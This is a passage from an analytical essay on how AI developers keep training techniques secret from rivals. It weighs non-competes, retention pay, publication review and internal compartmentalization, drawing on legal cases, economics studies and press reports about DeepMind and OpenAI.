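| Non-compete, paid or unpaid | Britain and most US states, within limits; void in California | Plans and techniques that go stale before it ends |
| Garden leave | Britain, if the contract provides for it; in California, doubtful once the employee wants to go | The same, for the length of the notice period |
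| Retention pay | Nearly everywhere, if it rewards staying | The departure, until the money is paid |
| Exit interview | Everywhere | Forgotten files, open accounts and careless talk |
| Confidentiality agreement | Everywhere, if it isn't too broad | Deliberate disclosure by people who fear a lawsuit |

AI developers can't solve the problem by agreeing not to recruit from each other. Several Silicon Valley companies, including Apple and Google, had such agreements in the 2000s. The Justice Department challenged them as antitrust violations in 2010, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a class action by their employees.

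### Waiting periods at Google DeepMind and in finance

Garden leave is a paid notice period in which a departing employee does no work and may not start another job. A non-compete applies after the job ends, although some employers pay for that time too. Google DeepMind has used non-competes for some of its British staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025, from interviews with former employees, that these usually lasted six months for people working on Google's Gemini models and a year for some senior researchers. Google replied that it used them selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

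English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. A one-year non-compete might pass this test for someone who knows the plan for the next model but might not for a junior engineer. The rules may change, because the British government began consulting in November 2025 on whether to limit or ban non-competes.

The value of a waiting period depends on how quickly the secret loses its value. Suppose a technique gives its owner an advantage for 12 months, and a researcher who knows it resigns four months after its discovery. Without a waiting period, a rival gets eight months of benefit from it. A six-month wait cuts that to two months, and a one-year wait removes it. For a technique that stays valuable for five years, the same one-year wait is only a modest delay.

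Making a researcher wait a year before joining a new employer protects information better than it protects judgment. Details of a particular training run go stale quickly, and the researcher will have forgotten some of them after a year at home. A sense of which experiments are worth running lasts much longer. The researcher could also still pass on information by phone during the wait, though they would have less reason to do so before joining the new employer.

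The waiting period is unpopular with the researchers who have to serve it. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about their notice periods and non-competes, and he urged people not to sign them. He had an obvious interest in hiring those people, but a year away from a field that changes every few months does set a researcher back. Faster change makes a fixed waiting period more protective for the developer but also more damaging to the researcher, and a developer that demands one may lose candidates to a competitor that doesn't.

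Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading as an example of an industry that keeps its ideas secret. Quantitative trading firms commonly make departing staff wait a year or more before joining a competitor, often on full salary. Most of these firms are in places such as New York, Chicago and Florida, where courts will enforce a reasonable noncompete agreement.

Californian developers could also afford to pay departing researchers to wait before starting another job. Suppose a developer has 500 researchers, pays them an average of $1 million a year and loses 10% of them annually. Paying all 50 leavers to wait six months would cost $25 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Some researchers might accept, but the developer couldn't hold them to the deal if they had a better offer.

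Trading firms also have a better chance of noticing a leak. In 2024 Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium after two Jane Street traders moved there. Jane Street said that a strategy that had earned it about $1 billion the year before had become much less profitable because somebody else was making the same trades. The companies settled that December, so no court decided whether the traders had taken the strategy. A trading idea earns its owner less when others use it, and the owner can see the drop within weeks, whereas an AI developer's training method works just as well after a rival adopts it.

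### Pay, exit interviews and promises

Retention pay is the main legal tool in California. A developer grants shares or bonuses that the employee receives over several years, and an employee who leaves early forfeits the rest. In August 2025, OpenAI gave many of its research and engineering staff special awards, reportedly worth millions of dollars for some, to be paid over two years.

A developer in California can withhold unearned shares from a researcher who leaves, but it can't take back earned shares as punishment for joining a rival. This follows from a 1965 ruling by the state's Supreme Court that an employer couldn't cancel a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor. A state law that applies to contracts signed since January 2026 also bans many agreements that require staff to repay money if they quit, although it allows some signing bonuses with repayment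 terms of up to two years.

Retention pay stops keeping people at a company once they can sell their shares. Keegan reports in *Musk’s xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets* that Li sold about $7 million of xAI shares back to the company in July 2025, and xAI alleges that he copied its files on the day he completed the second sale. A rival can also replace whatever a recruit gives up, which is easy for a company willing to pay as much as Meta did. Competition for new staff pushes developers to loosen their terms. In December 2025, OpenAI dropped its rule that new employees had to stay six months before receiving any of their shares.

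An exit interview takes little effort by comparison. Besides the steps that RAND lists at ISL2, the company can ask where else its information might be and have the researcher sign a statement that they have returned everything. xAI had Li sign such a statement and alleges that it was false. So the procedure won't stop someone who intends to lie, but it may well catch the more common case of a researcher who has forgotten about old notes on a home computer.

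Writing to a departing researcher's new employer can help a developer in court later. The new employer's liability for trade secrets depends partly on whether it knew, or had reason to know, that the information was secret. xAI's case failed in June partly on this point. The letter could identify the subjects on which the researcher holds secrets, without giving away details. If the researcher then worked on exactly those subjects, the new employer would find it harder to claim ignorance. The letter would have to be specific, because the recipient couldn't tell from a warning about all of machine learning which subjects involved secrets.

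To protect itself from lawsuits, the new employer can tell candidates before an interview not to reveal anything confidential, and can assign a recruit to different work for the first few months. These measures also protect the former employer's secrets, but they depend on the new employer wanting to avoid those secrets more than it wants to have them.

Confidentiality agreements are lawful in California and last beyond the job, but they too have limits. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), the state's Court of Appeal considered one that a quantitative trading firm had used. Its definition of confidential information was so broad that it would effectively have kept a former trader out of his field for life, and the court treated it as an illegal non-compete. An AI developer that declared everything about training large models confidential would risk the same result. (Agreements can also be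 broad enough to silence staff who have safety concerns, which is a separate problem.)

For most people, the agreement probably works through conscience and reputation more than the threat of a lawsuit. A researcher who expects to change jobs again has some reason not to become known for handing over a former employer's secrets. This is a weak control against a spy, but it may work fairly well on an ordinary researcher, who would happily discuss general methods with new teammates but feel uncomfortable sharing last month's results.

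### What would show how much knowledge moves

None of these cases or practices shows how much information departing researchers take to their next employer. Court cases mostly involve people who copied files, because those are the people employers catch. The patent studies measure whether an industry invents more when its staff can change jobs, not what any one person took to a new job.

A better test would start with dated records. Several developers could deposit short, sealed descriptions of their new techniques with a trusted third party, along with a list of who knew each one. Some years later, when the techniques no longer mattered commercially, the third party could check when each rival began using them. If rivals that had hired someone who knew a technique adopted it an average of five months after its discovery, and other rivals took 11 months, hiring that person would seem to have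 saved about six months.

Even this could mislead, because companies tend to recruit people for work they have already started. A rival that was about to discover a technique anyway might hire an expert on it and then discover it before other rivals do. Comparing recruits who knew the technique with recruits from the same team who didn't would solve part of this problem.

Google DeepMind may already be able to run a smaller study of whether waiting periods protect what its researchers know. Some of its London researchers have to wait six months or a year before joining a competitor, while its Californian researchers can start at once. If rivals tend to catch up soon after a Californian leaves but not after a Londoner finishes waiting, then much of the value of what researchers know lies in details that go out of date, and waiting periods protect that value. If both groups help their new employers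 equally, the value lies mostly in lasting skill, and a waiting period only postpones the transfer. For the comparison to work, the two groups would have to be doing similar work, and Google would need to learn roughly when its rivals adopted particular methods, which is the information developers are least willing to share with each other.

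## Does publication give away what matters?

Publishing a developer's insights gives them to every rival at once, including those abroad, whereas a researcher who changes jobs takes them to only one. Few bank clerks or engineers with security clearances expect to publish their work, but AI researchers usually have, and for years their employers let them.

### What publishing is worth to researchers

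Papers are an AI researcher's public record. Doctoral students need them to get research jobs, and an established researcher with several well-known papers can show any other employer what they can do, which gives them bargaining power with their current one. Big conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML are also job fairs, where companies rent booths and recruiters look for people whose papers they liked.

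The economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much pay scientists give up to be allowed to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), he compared different job offers made to the same person. Comparing salaries across firms doesn't work well because firms that allow publishing tend to attract better scientists, who earn more everywhere. Stern surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs, most of them finishing postdoctoral fellowships, and used the answers of 66 who had at least two research offers, for a total of 166 offers.

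Salaries differed little between biologists who were allowed to publish and those who weren't, but among offers to the same biologist, those that allowed publishing paid about 25% less. At that rate, a biologist with a $60,000 offer from a firm that allowed publishing could expect about $79,000 from one that didn't.

Stern's design is clever, but the sample is small. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on about a dozen that didn't. When Stern left out academic jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant.

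Later surveys suggest that scientists vary widely around that average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates how they would trade publishing against pay. Some would hardly give up publishing for any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. Candidates from top institutions, and those who thought themselves especially able, wanted more money to give it up. *The Price of Silence*, their earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, concludes that a firm can keep its research secret cheaply by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but that these people may be less able.

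None of these studies covers AI researchers. If Stern's figure did apply to them, a developer with 500 researchers who each accept $1 million a year because they can publish would have to pay each of them about $310,000 more if it stopped them from publishing, or $155 million a year in total. A leading developer could afford that, so the extra salary cost alone probably won't keep it publishing. Losing its best people would be a bigger worry, and some outsiders are already trying to recruit on this basis. The Information (2026) reported in June that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging academics to publish openly instead of joining big technology companies.

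A ban on papers could also push some disclosure into job interviews, where the old employer can't review it. For a researcher with no recent publications, the obvious other way to show ability is to describe unpublished work to the interviewer. xAI's failed suit against OpenAI was about a presentation of this kind.

### Defense practice is more open than it sounds

The US government's general rule for basic research is much more permissive than the rules for weapons laboratories, which people who want defense-style secrecy usually have in mind. President Reagan set the general rule in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It says that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research here means basic and applied research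 whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

The directive makes classification the way to control research when national security requires it. The agency funding the research must decide whether to classify it before awarding the grant or contract, and then review its grants periodically. It may not restrict how researchers report unclassified work, except as provided by statute.

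The directive followed a 1982 study by a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and its cover memo left the administration a loophole. The Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), a memo to the military services, still cited the directive as policy 23 years after it was issued.

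NSDD-189 doesn't oblige AI developers to publish anything. It covers federally funded work at universities and laboratories and explicitly excludes proprietary research, which companies ordinarily keep to themselves. Its evidence is also about a different kind of research. Few university papers of the early 1980s could have made a Soviet weapon ten times cheaper to develop, whereas Harris and Harris's sources thought one insight could sometimes make a model ten times cheaper to train.

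But the directive shows that following defense practice needn't mean reviewing every paper. Intelligence officers have to submit their writing for prepublication review, while professors with unclassified military grants generally don't. The government tries to settle which rule applies before the work begins. AI developers tend to decide after seeing the result, when they know how valuable it is and how it makes them look.

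### How far the norm still holds

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and listed its training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the training method and the computing power used. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Such omissions have since become normal. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, developers no longer disclose training code, model size, the amount of data or the length of training for several of the systems that took the most resources to build, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

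Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer and then tightened its rules. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times story based on accounts from seven current and former scientists. They said that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, and that the aim was to protect the company's lead. The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). By June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a sense that science mattered less there than in the years just before ChatGPT. These insider accounts don't include how many papers the company delayed or stopped.

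Meta and the leading Chinese developers are harder to place, because they have released the weights of many models. Stanford (2025) reported on an index that scores 13 companies on how much they disclose, and described DeepSeek and Meta as "quite opaque" even though they are major open developers. DeepSeek has published its training methods in unusual detail, but the index also covers matters such as energy and water use, on which DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and seven others disclosed nothing important. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company is keeping its algorithmic insights secret.

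Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the index's latest results, and FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* gives the change in the average score. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) looked at downloads of open models, and *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted conference papers. Together with the AI Index, they give a mixed picture:

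| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness for judging secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at five leading AI conferences | 1,206 (2014) | 12,026 (2024) | Covers the whole field, mostly people outside frontier developers |
| Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI | 33 (2021) | 41 (2024) | Doesn't separate companies from universities |
| Average transparency score, out of 100 | 58 (2024) | 40 (2025) | The criteria and the companies changed, and few criteria concern methods |
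| Share of open-model downloads where the developer disclosed its training data | Over 79% (2022) | 39% (2025) | Measures data, and what people download rather than what companies release |

The field publishes more than ever, while the leading companies disclose less about their best systems. An annual count of each developer's papers on training methods would be much better evidence than any row in the table, because the total number of papers could rise even as the number of important ones falls.

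### Does secrecy buy time?

How much a developer gains by withholding a paper depends on how long its insight stays valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this can be anywhere from weeks to years, but they don't estimate how many insights last only weeks or how many last years.

The most cited case is OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 without publishing the training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with a paper explaining its training method. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) treats this as a sign that governments couldn't restrict information about algorithms for very long, and that trying probably wouldn't be worth it except in extremely narrow and dangerous areas.

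Four months is a short lead, but it is counted from the release. Press reports of a reasoning project at OpenAI date from November 2023. If the main idea existed by then, OpenAI had it for about 14 months before DeepSeek published a working equivalent, and for the first ten of those months customers couldn't see that such a model was possible. The release also gave a lot away. OpenAI announced that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, which showed competitors what to try.

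It is also a single case, and people remember it because the rival was fast. If a developer has a technique that nobody has matched in three years, outsiders probably don't know it exists.

Outsiders can infer some insights from a model's behavior much more easily than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the idea of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that others easily notice and reverse-engineer, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power a developer used for training, according to the AI Index, even though the leading companies have stopped reporting the size of their models. So a developer that publishes nothing can keep subtle efficiency tricks secret much more easily than a new kind of product.

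Some secrets may last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models whether developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, notes that leading companies may be able to stop their innovations from spreading. Some innovations also work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and supporting software, so they would be of limited use to a thief. If enough progress takes these forms, smaller developers could catch up much more slowly, though in the model they still catch up eventually unless shared progress stops completely. This argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate how many months a given secret is worth.

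How long a secret lasts also depends on whether rivals who discover it publish it. Suppose five rivals each have a 5% chance per month of discovering a technique independently. If only one of them publishes its discoveries, the chance that the technique is still unpublished after a year is 0.95^12, or 54%. If all five publish, it is 0.95^60, or about 5%. A single open developer, as DeepSeek was with R1, therefore limits how long everyone else's secrets stay valuable. As more developers stop publishing, each one's secrets last longer, which makes secrecy more attractive to all of them.

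### How much a paper gives away

It is hard to measure how much progress came from published ideas because studies of the question rely on public documents. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) traced the innovations behind the ten largest publicly documented language models to the companies responsible for them, but this method misses techniques that a company never described and models that nobody documented. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much computing power researchers used to develop new techniques. It similarly relies on the experiments that appear in the final papers, which mostly report what worked.

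A paper describes the method that worked but usually leaves out the months of failed attempts. The departing engineer Gilson describes takes knowledge of those failures to the next employer, so in this respect a resignation gives away more than a paper does.

Publication can still save a competitor a lot of money. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Nobody knows how much of that went into finding the V3 recipe. A rival that reads the paper still has to pay for its own training run, but it can skip many of the experiments that came before.

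Even a published idea may go unused for years. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, but most companies recognized its commercial value only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Five conferences had 12,026 papers in a single year, and a large part of the difficulty is knowing which of those ideas work on a very large model. An insider could therefore do real damage by sending a rival ten titles and saying that those ideas work at scale. Publication review wouldn't catch this leak because the papers would already be public, and an outsider couldn't learn the same thing by reading them.

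### Ways to publish less without stopping

Instead of publishing nothing, developers can review papers according to their sensitivity, delay some of them, or publish safety research while withholding training methods.

RAND places publication review at ISL4, among the defenses against states, but Google DeepMind appears to have adopted it for commercial reasons. In either case, the burden depends on how many papers go through the full process. If every paper does, researchers with harmless results wait behind those with sensitive ones, and may stop writing papers.

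NSDD-189 suggests improving on this by deciding at the start of a project whether its results can be published. A developer could tell one team that it may publish whatever it finds, and another that its work will stay secret for at least a year. Researchers would then know the terms before choosing a project. Sauermann and Roach's results suggest that quite a few would accept the secret ones without extra pay. But the open team might unexpectedly discover something very valuable, so the developer would need some power to reconsider. If it used this power often, researchers would have little reason to trust its promise to let them publish.

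Delaying a paper, like making a departing researcher wait, works best for insights that lose their value quickly. The authors can still publish eventually, but they may lose the credit for being first. With the five rivals described above, the chance that a rival publishes the technique during a six-month embargo is about 26% if one of them publishes its discoveries, and 79% if all five do. So an embargo hurts researchers most in a field where everyone else publishes, which is also where it protects the developer least.

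The third option fits some of what companies already do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. Within this category, the companies' research increasingly focused on aligning models and testing them before release, and less on what happens once people use them. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's web articles and publications from 2015 to 2025, found that safety and risk dominated both. However, the study counted ethical vocabulary, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI still publishes about training.

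Safety research can't always be separated from methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as research on getting AI systems to do what people want, and it became one of the most valuable commercial techniques in the field. In 2017, a rule of "publish safety, withhold methods" would not have made clear whether to publish it. The rule works better for test results, descriptions of failures and ways of detecting misuse, which other developers need and which don't make a rival's model much more capable.

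### Review can also hide bad news

Anyone with the power to stop a paper because it reveals a secret can also stop it because it is embarrassing. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Holding back the work on OpenAI is a little surprising, since a competitor's flaws don't embarrass Google. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid a quarrel in which each company published the other's failures.

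The same worry applies to outsiders. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. A Russian-language summary of the story, *OpenAI и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ*, adds that the companies were considering having staff watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working for several rival developers at once. It also reports researchers' concern that the information a company calls a trade secret is often the same information that shows a model's risks.

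Companies can reasonably ask to review an evaluator's draft and remove particular technical details, but not to veto its conclusions. An evaluator with deep access sees valuable secrets, and someone at the company has to read the draft to find out whether it contains any. An evaluator who works for three developers could also carry insights between them without meaning to. But reporting that a model helped a tester get around a safeguard gives away much less than describing how the company trained the model.

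Experience in computer security is mildly encouraging. Software companies long argued that disclosing how their products worked would hurt innovation. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that disclosure increased anyway and doesn't seem to have crippled the industry. The comparison is imperfect because a company can usually fix a software flaw after someone reveals it, but can't take back a training method once a rival has learned it.

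Government review has a limit that company review lacks. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court held that the CIA could block a former officer from publishing classified information, but not unclassified information or anything the government had officially disclosed. A developer could set similar limits by requiring its reviewers to name the secret each deletion protects, finish within a month, and allow appeals to someone outside the research and communications departments. It would also help to decide at the start whether a project can be published, because the decision could not then depend on whether the results were embarrassing.

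### What data would settle it

Each developer already has much of the necessary information and could report how many papers its staff submitted for review each year, how many it delayed or rejected, and why, without describing any of them. An outside auditor could then read a sample of the rejected papers and check whether reviewers were harsher on results that made the company look bad. If reviewers rejected 30% of the unflattering papers and 10% of equally technical flattering ones, it would be hard to attribute the difference to trade secrets.

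A developer would need an experiment to find out whether secrecy delays its rivals. It could take papers that its reviewers found borderline, publish a randomly chosen half immediately, and publish the rest a year later. With help from rivals or a trusted third party, it could then check when others started using each technique. If rivals adopted the delayed techniques nearly as early as those published immediately, the embargo achieved little, whereas a gap of ten months would mean it had delayed them for most of the year.

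The borderline papers wouldn't include a developer's most valuable insights, because no company would publish those at random. Old secrets may be the best available evidence about such insights. Developers could disclose techniques from 2022 and 2023 that they no longer need to protect, with the dates they first used them, and historians of the field could work out how long each one took to appear elsewhere.

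## Can frontier research be done with narrower access?

A developer can stop publishing and still let every employee see its best techniques. If fewer people could see each technique, fewer could leak it, and a thief who took over one employee's account would get less. But some researchers would work without information they could have used. Aschenbrenner guessed that tight security would slow research by 10%, while Thiergart and others expect a larger slowdown. A good part of their disagreement is about how much this missing information would slow research.

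### Why a small team wants to see so much

The parts of a frontier model depend on each other. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared two language models trained with about the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights, learned from more than four times as much text, and did better on most tests. The right size for a model therefore depends on how much good text the company has. An architecture team that couldn't see the data team's results might have kept building models that were too big.

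Debugging needs even wider access. When a large training run goes wrong, the cause may be a bad batch of text, a mistake in the code, a faulty chip, or a number format that saves memory but makes training unstable. The engineer can't list in advance which files they will need. If the run costs $2 million a day, a two-day wait for permission to read the right file costs $4 million.

Boundaries between teams also make useful combinations of techniques harder to find. Suppose a developer has 12 promising techniques, and any of the 66 possible pairs might help or spoil each other. If the developer divides the techniques equally among three compartments, only 18 pairs have both techniques in the same compartment, and nobody is well placed to notice how the other 48 interact. Most of those pairs probably don't matter, but the researchers can't tell beforehand which ones do.

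So it matters a lot where developers divide access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several possible boundaries. One separates new architectures from methods of processing training data, which would have made the Chinchilla result harder to find. Another separates existing capabilities from future research directions. This should hinder research much less, because few researchers need to know future plans to run their current experiments.

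But broad access is partly a habit from when these companies were small. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, saw the company grow from 1,000 to 3,000 people in little more than a year (excerpted in Willison, 2025). If a file stayed open to every employee over that period, its number of potential readers tripled without anyone deciding to share it more widely.

If 300 of those 3,000 people work on training, closing the training code to the other 2,700 removes 90% of its potential readers and barely slows research. Cutting the remaining 300 to 30 would remove only another 9% of the original readers and cause most of the disruption. Those 300 also understand the code best, so a developer worried about state espionage can't ignore the risk they pose. But a developer that has never tried limiting the code to the people who work on training can't yet say that secrecy and research are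 incompatible.

### The bank controls, one at a time

Segregation of duties requires steps that someone can specify before the work starts, as a bank can for a wire transfer. A researcher who suspects that a new data mixture will help may run a small test, look at the result, change the code and try again, perhaps ten times in an afternoon. If one person had to propose each test, another run it and a third interpret it, they would spend much of the afternoon explaining things to each other. All three would also learn the technique, so the control would make the secret less safe.

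Some of a developer's work has fixed steps that can be divided between people. One engineer can write a change to the main code and another approve it, as many software companies already require. A team that didn't train a model can test it before release. The administrator who grants access to a compartment shouldn't be able to erase the record of doing so.

These arrangements make it harder to sabotage a model, fake a result or hide unauthorized access. They do little against leaks, because someone who leaks a technique doesn't have to change anything. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, notes this limit in GitHub, a service many companies use to store code. A company can require reviews before anyone merges a change, but this doesn't limit what an account can read. Bank controls mainly protect the accuracy of records, so they are better suited to keeping a developer's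 code accurate than to keeping it secret.

Two-party authorization suits rare and serious acts. Few people have a reason to copy model weights, and an approver who gets five requests a week can ask about each one. Anthropic uses the control this way. Researchers read and discuss work far too often for the same approach to be practical. If 500 researchers each opened 50 files, documents or search results a day, and each approval took one minute, the 25,000 requests would keep about 52 people busy full time. Those people would probably soon approve everything without looking.

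A useful middle ground is to require the second approval when someone joins a compartment, not each time they read something in it. A person might join a few compartments a year, so the approver has time to ask why. The same rule could cover copying a whole code repository or giving an AI system access to a new project.

Mandatory leave does nothing about a technique a researcher has already learned. It is more useful against the smaller set of abuses that need upkeep, such as an unauthorized copying program that breaks every few days, or an informal arrangement in which someone outside a compartment gets its results by asking a friend inside. It may also reveal that nobody else can reproduce a research result, which is worth knowing even if the cause is an honest mistake.

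Leave and job rotation also conflict with need-to-know, because the substitute has to learn the job. If five people know a technique and the developer rotates one post a year to a newcomer, eight people know it after three years. The developer could choose substitutes who already know the technique, but in a group of five they would be close colleagues of the absent person and might not check that person's work very hard. Banks don't have this problem, because a clerk who learns how another clerk processes payments learns nothing valuable to a competitor.

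### Dr. Chen's question

Compartmentalization is the control that most directly limits what insiders can read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a scenario at an imaginary developer, whose training team has found a recipe that trains a model of a given ability with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on a separate team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data so that her team can decide what to collect next.

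The scenario is mostly about what an attacker could get. It describes Dr. Chen's procedures in detail but not how long they take, so the last column below is a judgment about how each procedure would affect her work.

| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | How it reaches her | Likely cost to her work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments | The full recipe, its settings and the analysis behind it | A colleague pastes it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | Almost none |
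| ISL1 | The full recipe | She reads it in the training team's repository | Almost none |
| ISL2 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | Her manager asks the training team's leader | A short wait, and she can't check the summary |
| ISL3 | A summary without the techniques or settings | The compartment's owner authorizes it, a member writes it, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert | A longer wait, and each new question needs the same procedure |
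| ISL4 | A similar summary, marked so that a leaked copy can be traced to her | Two members approve it, and it moves between separately encrypted systems | Restrictions follow the summary into documents she writes from it |
| ISL5 | A similar summary | Office staff pass on her request, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand over a storage device | She doesn't know whom to ask, and can't discuss the answer with its authors |

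At ISL3 and above, the two compartments have code names that reveal nothing about the work, ALPINE for the recipe and SUMMIT for the data.

What Dr. Chen receives changes most between ISL1 and ISL2, when a summary replaces the full recipe. From ISL2 to ISL5, she gets roughly the same kind of answer through a slower and more secure channel. This is a little surprising, because RAND treats ISL2 as an easy level. It may well be easy for most employees, but somebody in Dr. Chen's position loses the important information at that level.

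Whether a summary is good enough depends on how well she can frame the question. Suppose the training team tells her that the recipe works best when 30% of the text is computer code. That might be true only because of how the recipe orders the text, and a different order might favor mathematics. She might have noticed this if she had seen the full recipe, but from the summary she doesn't know to ask, and the person who wrote it may not realize that her team could supply more mathematics.

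These delays add up because each research question depends on the answer to the one before. Suppose she needs six rounds of questions. If a round takes two days at ISL2, she finishes in 12 days. At one week per round she needs six weeks, and at three weeks per round, more than four months. If competitors will discover the recipe in six months anyway, the slowest pace uses up most of the company's head start.

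In return, compartments give the developer a lot of protection. Without them, an attacker who takes over any one of dozens of accounts gets a recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing in RAND's scenario. At ISL2, an attacker who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets only her team's material and the summary. At ISL4, even complete control of her team's servers reveals nothing more about the recipe than the summary. At ISL5, an attacker has to mount a separate operation against each compartment.

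An ALPINE researcher who decides to leak still knows the recipe at every level. Compartments reduce how many people know it and how much else each of them knows. They also depend on the summary's writer to judge what an expert could work out from it, and a good answer to Dr. Chen's question might nearly give away the technique.

RAND's ISL4 also adds "canary traps", which could hinder researchers, although the scenario doesn't discuss them. A canary trap is a version of a document with slight alterations that identify who had it if it leaks. One of RAND's examples is a training recipe with small changes. If a colleague tried to use that version, the false setting could waste an expensive experiment. The developer would therefore have to alter only details that don't affect the results, and in a new recipe it may not know which details those are.

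Up to ISL4, the developer could compromise by admitting Dr. Chen, or one trusted member of her team, to ALPINE. That person could then read the recipe and tell the team what data to collect without explaining exactly why. ISL5 rules this out because nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is particularly hard on AI research.

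### OpenAI's tents

The best public evidence about narrower access at a frontier developer comes from a July 2025 Financial Times article, which cited unnamed people close to OpenAI. Several outlets summarized the article, so their reports and the original count as one piece of evidence. OpenAI had introduced what it called information tenting, in which employees could see a project only after being admitted to it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes tents as closing off code, data and even conversations between teams.

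McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, dates the first changes at OpenAI to the summer of 2024, with more after DeepSeek's release the following January. While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, code-named Strawberry, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI said it was investing in security generally and not responding to a specific incident.

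The system caused friction. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. When an engineer needs only one part of a project, such as how much memory the model uses, a tent with a single boundary forces the company to either admit the engineer to all of it or withhold that information. The same person said OpenAI was later letting more people into the parts they needed without showing them the rest.

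That refinement makes sense, but it takes a lot of administration. A company with ten secret projects of three parts each has 30 access decisions to make about every employee. For 3,000 employees that is 90,000 decisions, and each can go out of date when the employee changes teams. Most are easy refusals, and software can apply a rule to a whole team, but someone still has to notice when the rule no longer fits the team's work.

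SiliconANGLE reports that the compartments slowed development, without saying by how much. OpenAI still released o1 and then better models, so tenting didn't stop frontier research, but outsiders can't tell how quickly it would have released them without tenting. Gizmodo gives one example of fast work in this environment. French-Owen described a company that divided information among separate chat workspaces with layers of permission, where his team built the coding product Codex in seven weeks. A product team with a clear goal may work inside one compartment much more easily than a team searching for a new training method.

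It is also hard to tell whether the tents kept anything secret. Press reports of OpenAI's reasoning project don't show that the tents leaked, because the reports predate them. DeepSeek matched o1 quickly, but it could have done so through its own work.

Newer reporting suggests that OpenAI applied compartments unevenly. In November 2026, Reuters published an investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). According to five people familiar with the company's practices, OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its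 code or the model weights.

Both accounts could be true. A company can forbid people from discussing a project in the cafeteria while leaving some of the project's code where they can read it. The five sources also described concerns dating back to before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so some may no longer apply. OpenAI has been working on the problem, and in August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the sources.

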